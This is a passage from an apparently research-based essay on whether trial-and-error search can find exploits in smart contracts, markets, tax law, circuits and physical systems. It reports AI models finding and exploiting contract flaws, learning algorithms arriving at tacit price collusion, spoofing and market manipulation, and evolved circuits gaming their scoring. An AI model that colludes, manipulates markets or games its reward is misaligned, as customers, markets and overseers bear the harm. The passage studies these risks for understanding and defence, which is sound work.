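The test on new contracts is the most realistic, because an attacker usually doesn't know in advance which contracts have flaws. Xiao and colleagues started with 9.4 million contracts and kept the 2,849 that people were trading and that had public source code and at least $1,000 available to trade against. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found two new flaws. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, and exploiting the flaws would have left a profit of $218. Four days later, a real attacker independently used one of the flaws to take about $1,000.

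Finding the more valuable flaw may not have required any understanding. A function that was supposed to calculate a user's rewards also gave the caller extra tokens each time. A fuzzer that called every function and checked its own balance could have detected this. GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract. If a processor costs five cents an hour and runs 1,000 trials a second, the same money would buy about 88 million trials. So blind search may well be competitive for flaws that a single call can exploit, while reading the code helps more when an exploit takes several steps.

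The amount of money an attacker would keep is harder to estimate, because a copying bot might steal the proceeds of any exploit that went through the public pool. But attackers can profit from smaller exploits than defenders can. Gervais and Zhou calculate that if one contract in 1,000 has a suitable flaw, an attacker makes a profit when exploits are worth $6,000, while a defender who reports flaws for a reward needs them to be worth $60,000.

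By contrast, the hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 had spent months preparing and tricking its employees into installing malicious software, according to Daily Voice's *Binance CEO Reveals Details On $6.3B Cryptocurrency Heist* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*, reports that they used a fake job interview and one of Binance's own AI tools. They could not have found either by running trials on a copy of public code.

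## Can trial and error find loopholes in markets, tax rules and laws?

Competition law in most countries forbids rivals from agreeing to raise prices, but it usually lets each of them set high prices independently. Pricing software that learned to keep prices high without any agreement would exploit this loophole, and customers would pay about as much as they would to a cartel. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, conclude that adopting such software would be legal in most jurisdictions.

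Markets, tax systems and courts are harder to search than smart contracts because nobody can copy them exactly. Researchers have had to write simplified versions and search those.

### Learning to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms selling similar products. Each product cost 1 to make. Firms that competed normally would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. Each firm had its own program, which chose every period from 15 prices ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

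The programs used Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Here a situation was the pair of prices that the firms had charged in the last period, so the table had 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. Each cell contains a score, Q, which estimates the profit that will follow from choosing that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

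new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α, which sets how far the score moves, was 0.15, and the discount factor δ, which sets how much later profits count, was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score. They started with no information about costs or customers and never built a model of the rival's behavior, so the experiment is a fair test of search without understanding.

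Prices settled in nearly every run, with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the main experiment, profits were 85% of the way there with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the future profits of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average. Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't respond to a price cut, and they ended up charging close to the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that Q-learners also adjusted to booms, when undercutting brings a larger immediate gain.

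At a typical setting, learning took 850,000 periods on average. At one price change a day, that is about 2,300 years.

### Too slow to matter?

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) argues that these pricing programs are no cause for alarm. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits earned after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the present value of a firm's profits. During those 165 periods, the programs choose their price at random more than 164 times. Random pricing looked profitable only because most of the prices available to the programs were above the competitive price. If the available prices were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 22% less than normal competition.

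They explain the slowness with a simpler version that has only two prices, high and low. When both programs happen to try the high price in the same period, each learns that it can be profitable. If only one tries it, that program loses money and learns the opposite. Punishing a rival is pointless while the rival chooses mostly at random. The programs therefore can't learn to collude until random choices fall to about half of the total, and collusion that can recover from a price cut isn't possible until that share falls below 30%. By then both programs try the high price at random in the same period only about 2% of the time, and this becomes rarer as they experiment less. Only about 43% of runs ended in strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones.

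A discount factor of 0.95 would be very strange for a firm that changed its prices daily, because the firm would value a dollar of profit a year away at less than a millionth of a cent. But den Boer and colleagues found that extremely patient programs hardly ever learned to collude in the two-price version, and 2,300 years is too long for any firm.

Firms could try to avoid the wait by training their programs in simulation, where a full run takes a few seconds of computing. But a firm can't copy its rival's program into the simulation. When Calvano and colleagues paired up programs that had trained with different partners, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level. Profits partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that was still tens of thousands of periods, or decades at one price change a day.

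A better algorithm helps more. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks, so learning about one price also updates the estimates for similar prices. It could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods. In 36% of Frick's tests, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

| Learner | Periods | At one price change a day | At one an hour | At one a second |
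|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues: Q-learning | 850,000 | 2,300 years | 97 years | 10 days |
| Frick: soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 137 years | 6 years | 14 hours |

So the objection is convincing for a shop that changes its prices daily, but much less so for financial markets, where programs can trade many times a second. Calvano and colleagues point this out, but add that their model would need major changes to represent a financial market.

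The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* also objects that the firms in these experiments use the same algorithm, with the same settings and menu of prices, and start at the same moment. Arranging all that might itself take an agreement, which would already be illegal.

### What happened at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the full study that Clark and Ershov summarise. The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as a user if at least two of four such measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified,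 mostly from the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues relied on differences between brands in how widely they had adopted the software, which probably reflect decisions at headquarters. They estimated that the software raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%. The estimates in Assad's earlier working paper were 9% overall and 28% in areas with two stations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

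Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A firm trying to make undercutting pointless would behave in roughly the same way.

This is good evidence that the software reduced competition, but weak evidence that it did so by trial and error. Nobody outside the companies knows which algorithms the stations used. A programmer may have written a price-matching rule, or competitors may have bought the same supplier's software, which could then coordinate their prices.

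The timing also suggests that the programs did not learn from scratch. According to Frick, margins took a couple of years to rise and prices changed about once an hour, so the programs had fewer than 20,000 periods to learn in. Frick's algorithm needs more than twice that many, and Q-learning more than 40 times. Suppliers say they train their software on past data first, which may have reduced how much it had to learn in the market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also describes learning in a live market as impractical for Q-learners.

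### High prices without a plan

Two studies from October 2026 looked more closely at whether the programs have learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, switched off their learning and examined the finished tables. Prices were high, and a price cut provoked the same response that Calvano and colleagues had seen. But the programs also cut their prices when a rival raised its own, which a cartel would have little reason to punish. In 914 pairs, prices would return to the same pattern from any starting point, so their return after a price cut doesn't show that a punishment has ended.

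The "punishment" also failed to protect the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best strategy for exploiting each partner would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. A one-period price cut did lose money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. But the programs kept their prices high because they had stopped experimenting before finding the more profitable strategies.

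Customers pay the same higher prices whether or not the programs have a strategy. If this account is right, the programs raised prices without learning what economists thought a cartel needed, which supports the argument that search without understanding can cause harm. The harm would also be less likely to last, since a competitor with a better search method could take advantage of the programs.

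In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They copied a running market, forced one agent to cheat in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Q-learners responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. Small language models trained by reinforcement learning learned only strategies that they were already inclined to try. When the training rival kept undercutting them, a price war would have deterred it and been profitable, but the models hardly ever started one and so never learned to. After Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned to fight them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like the forced ones.

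The Q-learners eventually discovered the price war because they tried everything. A language model's existing habits save it many trials, but they can be a handicap because they may rule out the one that works. Larger models that Tran and Yu only prompted also rarely punished. Only one of nine did so in the pricing game, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never fought one.

### Pushing a share price up

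Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied the same question in financial markets. The traders they study have private information about what an asset is worth. Trading heavily on it moves the price against them, so they would all earn more if they all held back. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that reinforcement-learning traders can learn to hold back without any agreement or intent.

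The learning traders hold back partly because they make the same mistake. A large order sometimes loses money because of random price movements, and the trader then stops trying large orders. When Tran and Yu repeated this kind of experiment, the traders held back in this way but never punished a rival that didn't hold back.

Market manipulation, in which traders artificially move a price to profit from it, is illegal in many countries. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a genetic algorithm would discover it. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions (buy one share, sell one share or do nothing), so there were about 10³⁸² possible lists. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists, ran each in a simulated market, kept the 400 that earned the most, and replaced most of the others with altered combinations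 of those 400. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated runs.

The winning list of trades called for heavy buying near the start, which pushed the price up. Other traders in the simulation took the rise as a sign of further gains and kept buying. Later trades in the list sold the shares to them at the higher price. Mizuta hadn't given the algorithm any trading strategies.

When Mizuta ran the same search on a fixed record of prices, as trading firms usually do when they test a strategy, it found no manipulative strategy. Instead, it learned to buy shares priced below their underlying value. Manipulation depends on the trader's orders moving the price, and prices in a fixed record don't respond to orders.

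The simulated market had that weakness because Mizuta's rules for the 900 other traders included a tendency to follow trends. The maximum weight on trends was 100 times the maximum weight on the share's underlying value, so this market was probably easy to manipulate. The other traders also behaved identically in every run unless the candidate's orders affected them. This let the search tune a schedule to one market, and Mizuta accepts that the schedule couldn't be tested on another. If each run had been a day on a real exchange, the search would have taken about 60,000 years.

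*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compared a learner that had no model of the market with a method that did. In the simulation, an order's lasting effect on the price grew much more slowly than the order's size. For example, an order for ten shares moved the price only 1.26 times as far as an order for one, so ten separate one-share purchases raised the price far more than a single ten-share sale lowered it. A trader could therefore profit by buying gradually and selling in large blocks, if trading costs were low enough.

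The model-based method used the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from noisy data. The learner had the same amount of data but no equations. When prices were fairly steady, the model-based method did better because its estimates were very accurate. With moderate random movement, its estimates became poor and the learner did better. When prices moved around a lot, both methods failed. So a search may do better without a model of the market than with one whose parameters are wrong.

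The available actions also limit what a trading program can discover. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a program trained only to maximise profit that learned spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders it did not intend to fill. It could learn this only if the researchers allowed it to place and cancel orders.

### Evolving a tax dodge

Taxes look like a natural target for search because a tax return ends in an amount owed, which a search can try to lower. Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues tried this in *Detecting tax evasion* (2016). They focused on a known American scheme called iBOB, in which a taxpayer passes an asset through several partnerships to inflate its recorded purchase cost. When a partnership then sells the asset, the sale appears to produce little or no taxable profit.

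Researchers evolved a population of tax schemes against a population of audit policies. Each scheme was a list of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships, and it scored well if it reduced tax without attracting an audit. Each audit policy gave points to suspicious features and scored well if it caught the schemes. When the audit policies began to catch one kind of scheme, the schemes changed, and then the audit policies adapted again.

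Before running the search, the researchers had to write a program that used part of partnership tax law to calculate the tax on any list of transactions. They also had to choose which transactions were possible and which features an auditor could see. As in many of the blockchain experiments, they knew of a scheme that worked and could make sure that the search had everything the scheme required. The study shows that evolution can explore variations on a scheme and anticipate how evaders might respond to a new audit policy. It is much weaker evidence that search could find an unknown loophole in the full tax code.

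In *Shelter Check* (2022), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed a more ambitious system that would look for tax-avoidance strategies in proposed laws, regulations and court rulings, so that officials could fix the wording before publishing it. The three had already shown how much preparation a conventional program needs. For a 2020 collection of test cases, they simplified nine sections of the US tax code and translated them by hand into a logical programming language. The full code runs to thousands of pages, and many loopholes depend on how distant parts of it interact.

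Language models can read the law without anyone translating it first, which removes much of this work, but a search still needs a way to test whether a loophole works. A program can check in seconds whether a blockchain exploit makes money, but whether a tax scheme works depends on what officials and judges will decide.

### Why a court is hard to search

An American tax case shows how unreliable a literal reading of the law can be. In 1928, Evelyn Gregory wanted to get some valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying the full tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it within days. Every step followed the words of the law on company reorganisations. The Board of Tax Appeals accepted the scheme in 1932, but an appeals court rejected it in 1934, as did the Supreme Court in 1935, because the second company had no business purpose.

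Counted as one trial in a search, this case took over six years and gave contradictory results along the way. At that rate, even the easiest search in the four-byte example, which needs only 64 trials, would take about 400 years. The final ruling also changed the target, because later courts used it to reject other schemes, whereas a program stays the same however many times a fuzzer crashes it.

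The most common result of trying out a tax scheme is also ambiguous. If a taxpayer files an aggressive return and hears nothing, the scheme may be legal, or nobody may have looked at it. The US tax authority generally has three years to object. Taxpayers can sometimes pay for a ruling in advance, but then they have to describe the scheme to the authority.

Rules that judge a transaction by its purpose are a particular problem for blind search. In 2010, Congress wrote the idea behind the Gregory decision into the tax code. Where the rule applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. A scheme that fails can bring a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. A search that scores schemes only by the tax they save will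 tend to produce transactions that make no sense for any other reason, and the rule rejects these. A good lawyer might find a plausible business reason for one of them, but would need to understand the transactions and the law to do it.

A lack of intent can defeat a tax scheme, but it can also protect people whose programs manipulate markets or fix prices. Mizuta cites Scopino's argument that current US rules may not hold someone responsible for building a trading program that manipulates the market if they didn't intend it to. Competition law has a similar gap because it depends on an agreement, and the pricing programs never make one.

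This suggests that markets are more exposed to trial and error than courts are, because a trade quickly produces a profit or loss and nobody has to interpret the result. In a 2022 talk reported in Schneier on Security's *Why AIs Will Become Hackers*, Schneier gave similar reasons for expecting finance to be among the first real-world systems that AI exploits, saying that it is lucrative and its rules are highly structured.

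### Loopholes that stay open

Software companies can fix a flaw soon after somebody finds it, but Schneier points out in Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* that human systems, including legal ones, change much more slowly. The damage from a loophole is roughly the yearly loss multiplied by the number of years it stays open. A loophole that costs the public $1 billion a year and takes six years to close would cost $6 billion in total, while a software flaw that caused losses at the same rate but was fixed in 60 days would cost about $160 million. So a search that found only a few legal loopholes could still do a lot of harm.

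A tax loophole can stay open for years after a government decides to close it. In October 2014, Ireland announced the end of the "Double Irish", an arrangement that multinational companies used to move profits to tax havens. Companies already using it could continue until the end of 2020.

Unlike a software patch, a court ruling can work retroactively. A court can reject a tax scheme years later and make the taxpayer pay what they owe, with penalties. This limits the damage from schemes that were never really legal, but not from arrangements like the Double Irish, which followed the law at the time.

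Schneier worries most about how many loopholes an AI could find. In the Belfer Center summary of his work, he says existing institutions couldn't cope with an AI that found hundreds in tax law or financial regulation at once. Like Blair-Stanek and colleagues, he suggests testing new tax laws for loopholes before they pass, but he warns that legislators may not fix the ones the tests find. Some loopholes survive because the people who benefit from them lobby to keep them.

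## Can trial and error find harmful weaknesses in physical systems?

In some ways, physical systems suit trial and error better than courts do, because a motor either burns out or keeps running and the laws of physics never change. But each trial happens in real time, on equipment that can break.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, ran an evolutionary search on a real chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a corner of the chip with 100 small logic cells and 1,800 bits of settings, which allow about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other.

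Telling the tones apart is easy for a circuit with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The search started with 50 random circuits. Thompson's equipment loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, or about 250,000 trials at five seconds each, and took two to three weeks.

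None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best put out a constant five volts whatever the tone. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then held cells at fixed values, one after another, to see which mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which. Engineers normally design circuits so that they can ignore such effects, because modelling them would mean solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon on the chip. The search used no model of the chip, so nothing excluded them. This is good evidence that search without understanding can use physical effects that designers ignore.

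Thompson's trial-and-error search succeeded under favorable conditions. No setting of the cells could damage the chip, so he could safely test anything. The score also rewarded tiny improvements. His earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a digital "1", failed.

The circuit was also fragile. It worked over the ten-degree temperature range it was exposed to during the search, but its output became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final circuits to another part of the same chip, the best one lost about 7% of its score. Another 100 generations, or roughly seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. An attack that relied on similar physical effects might therefore fail on another machine. The attacker could probably adapt it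 with far fewer trials than it took to find, but would have to run them on the victim's machine.

### An oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve a circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. At first Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to build on. He then rewarded any strong output, even noise, and ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

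Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the signals stayed stable enough to pass a test lasting two thousandths of a second. This is specification gaming, like Sims's falling towers, but on real hardware. The circuits exploited the extra reward that Layzell had added to get the search started.

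The real oscillators depended on their particular parts and surroundings too. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. Some circuits stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected, because it gave them a path to earth.

Bird and Layzell compare the radio to a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron solution, where metal threads grew along the paths that carried the most current and dissolved elsewhere. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day, the threads grew into an "ear" that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although nobody had designed the device to respond to sound.

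These experiments make it more plausible that a search could find an unexpected weakness in a physical device, especially if the device is small and the searcher owns it. They are weak evidence about serious harm, because none of the circuits controlled anything important.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is the strongest evidence that search without understanding can cause serious harm. Bacteria have no understanding of antibiotics, but random mutations make a few of them harder to kill. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply. Resistant infections kill large numbers of people every year. No programmer chose the search method or the scoring, so a programmer's understanding can't explain the result.

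Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic on a plate 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. They divided the plate into bands, with no antibiotic at the ends and higher doses towards the middle. The bacteria spread from the ends until the dose stopped them. Eventually a mutant that could survive the next dose appeared at the edge, and its descendants filled the next band. The bacteria took 10 to 12 days to reach the band with the highest dose and spread across it.

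When Baym and colleagues removed the middle bands, the bacteria could not get from no antibiotic to the highest dose. A single intermediate band let them through if its dose was not too high. The intermediate bands worked like the byte-by-byte signal in the four-byte example, because a partial solution brought an immediate benefit.

Trial and error finds a series of changes much faster when each change helps by itself. Suppose a population has a billion members, and reaching some goal takes four changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance per member per generation. If each change helps by itself, about 1,000 members get the first one in a single generation. They multiply until there are a billion of them, and then the second change is just as easy to find. If the changes help only when all four are present, each member has a one in 10²⁴ chance of getting them all in a generation, and the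 population would need about 10¹⁵ generations. At half an hour per generation, that is about 57 billion years, or roughly four times the age of the universe.

A vast population of bacteria can run so many trials at once only because each bacterium needs almost no food or space, and its death doesn't interrupt the search. The search can also succeed without finding the best solution. On the giant plate, the mutants that advanced were often less resistant than others trapped behind them, because they only had to be resistant enough and close to the edge.

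Natural selection shows that harm doesn't require understanding, but it is a poor guide to the resources an attacker would need for a search. Few human-made targets offer the conditions under which natural selection works, and a half-successful attack on a power grid may gain the attacker nothing.

### One machine and few trials

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists the obstacles engineers met when they tried to move reinforcement learning out of simulations. It predates today's AI models, but most of the obstacles come from the physical systems, so they still apply. Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings. There is often only one copy of the system, and rarely a good simulator. In slow systems, a single step can take from an hour to several months, and the result may appear only much later. Motors wear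 and pipes clog, so the same action may have a different effect a month later.

Thompson's search would have been impractical under these conditions. His 250,000 trials would have taken 28 years at one an hour, and almost 21,000 years at one a month. If each trial had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the chip, the chance of it surviving them all would have been about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹.

Some of these limits constrain attackers less than engineers. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that a learning system has to behave safely and reasonably well while it learns, and that owners often decide from its early performance whether to let it run on their equipment. An attacker who wants to wreck a machine doesn't need to avoid damaging it during trials. But most failed trials would do something less useful to the attacker, such as tripping a safety switch, and the operators would then look for the cause.

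Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that whenever one of these systems instructs a pilot to climb or descend, it also broadcasts a message about the event. Researchers, airlines and regulators collect these messages to look for problems. Someone who tested exploits on real aircraft would therefore give defenders a record of every trial that set off an instruction.

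### Robots that need less practice

The best figures on how many physical trials a learning system needs come from robotics. According to the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), most reinforcement-learning algorithms need millions of interactions, which take time, wear out hardware and can be unsafe. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that an early system, QT-Opt, used over 580,000 real grasps to learn to pick things up. At ten seconds a grasp, a single robot working nonstop would need about 67 days to make that many.

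Researchers now avoid training real robots from scratch. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. The researchers trained each robot in simulation first, because learning on the real one from the start would probably be very unsafe and slow. A person also had to reset the robot after each attempt. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes robots that improved through practice at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People still had to judge the results, correct mistakes and reset the scene, and an attacker would have to do without this help.

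Three studies from autumn 2026 needed far less practice than QT-Opt. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, 2026) taught a small walking robot to dribble a ball into a goal. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (*SimEX*, 2026) had language models write programs for robot arms and test most of their ideas in a rough simulation of the workspace. Wang, Bi and colleagues (*PyRUA-REAL*, 2026) had language models write and revise such programs through practice on real arms.

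| Task | Practice on the real robot | Other help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring goals | 30 minutes | Demonstrations and a learned model that predicts where the ball is | Scored every time in the final test |
| Folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates | Five trials per task, or about 10 minutes | A language model and a simulator | 26 successes in 30 attempts |
| Eight tasks, including stacking blocks and plugging in a network cable | About 1.5 to 45 hours before the first success | Language models and records of earlier attempts | 91.1% success on average during development |

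The first two studies also ran tests without some of the help. The walking robot often lost sight of the ball, and the learned model let it estimate where the ball had gone. A version that reacted only to its latest observation never scored in the test, despite the same amount of training. Hu and colleagues compared their approach with models that wrote the program in one go and models that learned only from physical trials. The best of these alternatives succeeded three times in 30.

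A delicate task can take a long time even with a language model. After ten days, the models Wang and colleagues used had still not written a program that could plug in the network cable by itself. The robot succeeded only when a model helped it during the task.

It can also be hard to tell whether a physical trial has succeeded. Gao and colleagues rewarded their robot when its own sensors indicated a goal, but the sensors sometimes registered goals that hadn't happened, so the researchers judged real goals separately. A search that relied on such a signal could learn to trigger the sensors without succeeding.

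Robots no longer need hundreds of thousands of trials, mainly because they now start with much more knowledge or can predict more of what will happen. This supports the reply's claim that search without understanding is too slow for most physical systems. It is much less reassuring about AI in general, because a system with the right knowledge may need only a few attempts.

### Searching for near collisions

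Defenders can search for weaknesses in simulation. Large aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems that track nearby planes and tell pilots to climb or descend in the last minute before a possible collision. The current system is TCAS, and its successor is ACAS X. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions for passenger and cargo jets at about one in 650 million flight hours. These jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so they have roughly one collision every eight or nine years, which is far too few to learn from.

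Test flights of aircraft collision avoidance systems cover too few encounters to find rare failures reliably. The developers of the version of ACAS X that will replace TCAS flew only 279 scripted encounters in their two main rounds of development tests, because such flights are expensive and have to keep the planes safely apart. Random simulation is slow because testers may need billions of encounters to measure how often a very rare failure happens.

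Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for failures of a prototype of ACAS X instead of waiting for them to turn up. They counted a failure when two planes came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method works like this:

1. The simulator sets up two planes on courses that are likely to bring them close together.
2. At each step, the search chooses a number that determines how the pilots fly when they aren't following an instruction.
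3. If the planes come too close, the search receives a large bonus. If they don't, it loses points equal to the smallest distance between them.
4. The search returns to the most promising sequences of numbers and varies what comes next.

The search also gets a higher score for likelier behaviour by the pilots. Its total score is:

score = Σ log p(xₜ) + R if the planes come too close, or Σ log p(xₜ) − d if they don't.

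Here p(xₜ) measures how likely the pilots' behaviour is at step t, R is the bonus and d is the smallest distance. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search looks for the most likely route to a failure. Without the log-probability term, the search could make one pilot swerve into the other plane at the last moment.

Lee and colleagues simulated each of 100 encounters 2,000 times and found failures in 18 of the encounters. The 200,000 simulations were about 700 times the number of encounters the developers flew. Plain random sampling found no failures in the same computing time.

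The failures usually had several causes. In one, a pilot took five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb. The two planes crossed in altitude during that time, so the pilot began climbing from below the other plane. The search also found encounters in which three planes received conflicting messages and all ended up with the same instruction, so they stayed at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

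Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that one system handled safely and the other didn't. They searched 2,700 encounters for each case, and found ten in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS failed. Regulators could use such a comparison to check whether a new version has weaknesses that the old one didn't.

This comes close to search without understanding. The search had no access to the code of ACAS X and no information about what the numbers it chose meant. But people had put a great deal of knowledge into the simulator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) calls it "quite complicated", with separate models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots. The traffic model was based on radar records. For the version of that model built before ACAS X, the records covered much of the continental United States for nine months. Somebody also had to define a failure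 and choose a measure of how close each simulation had come to one. Lee and colleagues say that a suitable measure can greatly speed up the search.

An attacker would find most of these failures hard to use. They tend to require two pilots to make unusual manoeuvres at exactly the wrong moments, and the search could arrange that only because it controlled both pilots. The failures are more useful to a defender, who can see why the software failed and change it. But the 82 encounters in which the search found no failure offer a defender little reassurance, since it may have missed one. Katz and colleagues note that stress testing gives no guarantees, whereas formal verification can.

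## Does finding exploits in the world require a model of it?

Robots need fewer trials when they can predict what their actions will do, but that doesn't prove that prediction is necessary. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently just by acting and reacting. A search that learns only from its own trials works in much the same way. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody intended it to.

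### What the theorem proves

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, chooses between at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. There is a fixed probability, P, that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular new state. A world model here means a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on their error.

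The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these in sequence make a longer goal, and a goal can also offer a choice of sequences. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

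For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Researchers call this guarantee a regret bound. If the best possible robot would deal with the faulty machine 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, a robot that meets the bound must do so at least 72% of the time.

The proof recovers the agent's model by offering it a series of choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and someone wants to learn from the agent how often a push opens it. They give the agent the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent must commit to one of these with its first action. If 30% of pushes open the door, a perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2. It switches when r is 3, because the door is more likely to open three times or fewer (65%) than four times or more (35%). They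 can infer from the switch that the probability is within about 0.06 of 0.3. Offering similar choices for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment, without anyone looking inside the agent.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less exact. If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

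With δ = 0.1, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of the goals (n) | Largest error if P = 0.2 | Largest error if P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.0047 |
| 1,001 | 0.019 | 0.0015 |

So the agent must know roughly how likely common events are, but it can be badly wrong about rare ones. At depth 101, its choices might imply that a one-in-1,000 event never happens, or that it happens nearly six times as often as it does.

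If an action always has the same result, P in the formula is either 0 or 1, and the largest possible error is zero. Most programs respond the same way to the same input in the same state. An agent that met the theorem's conditions in such a program would therefore know what every input does. That includes every exploit, because taking over the machine is one of the goals the agent must be able to achieve. No real system comes close to this, so the theorem describes an ideal.

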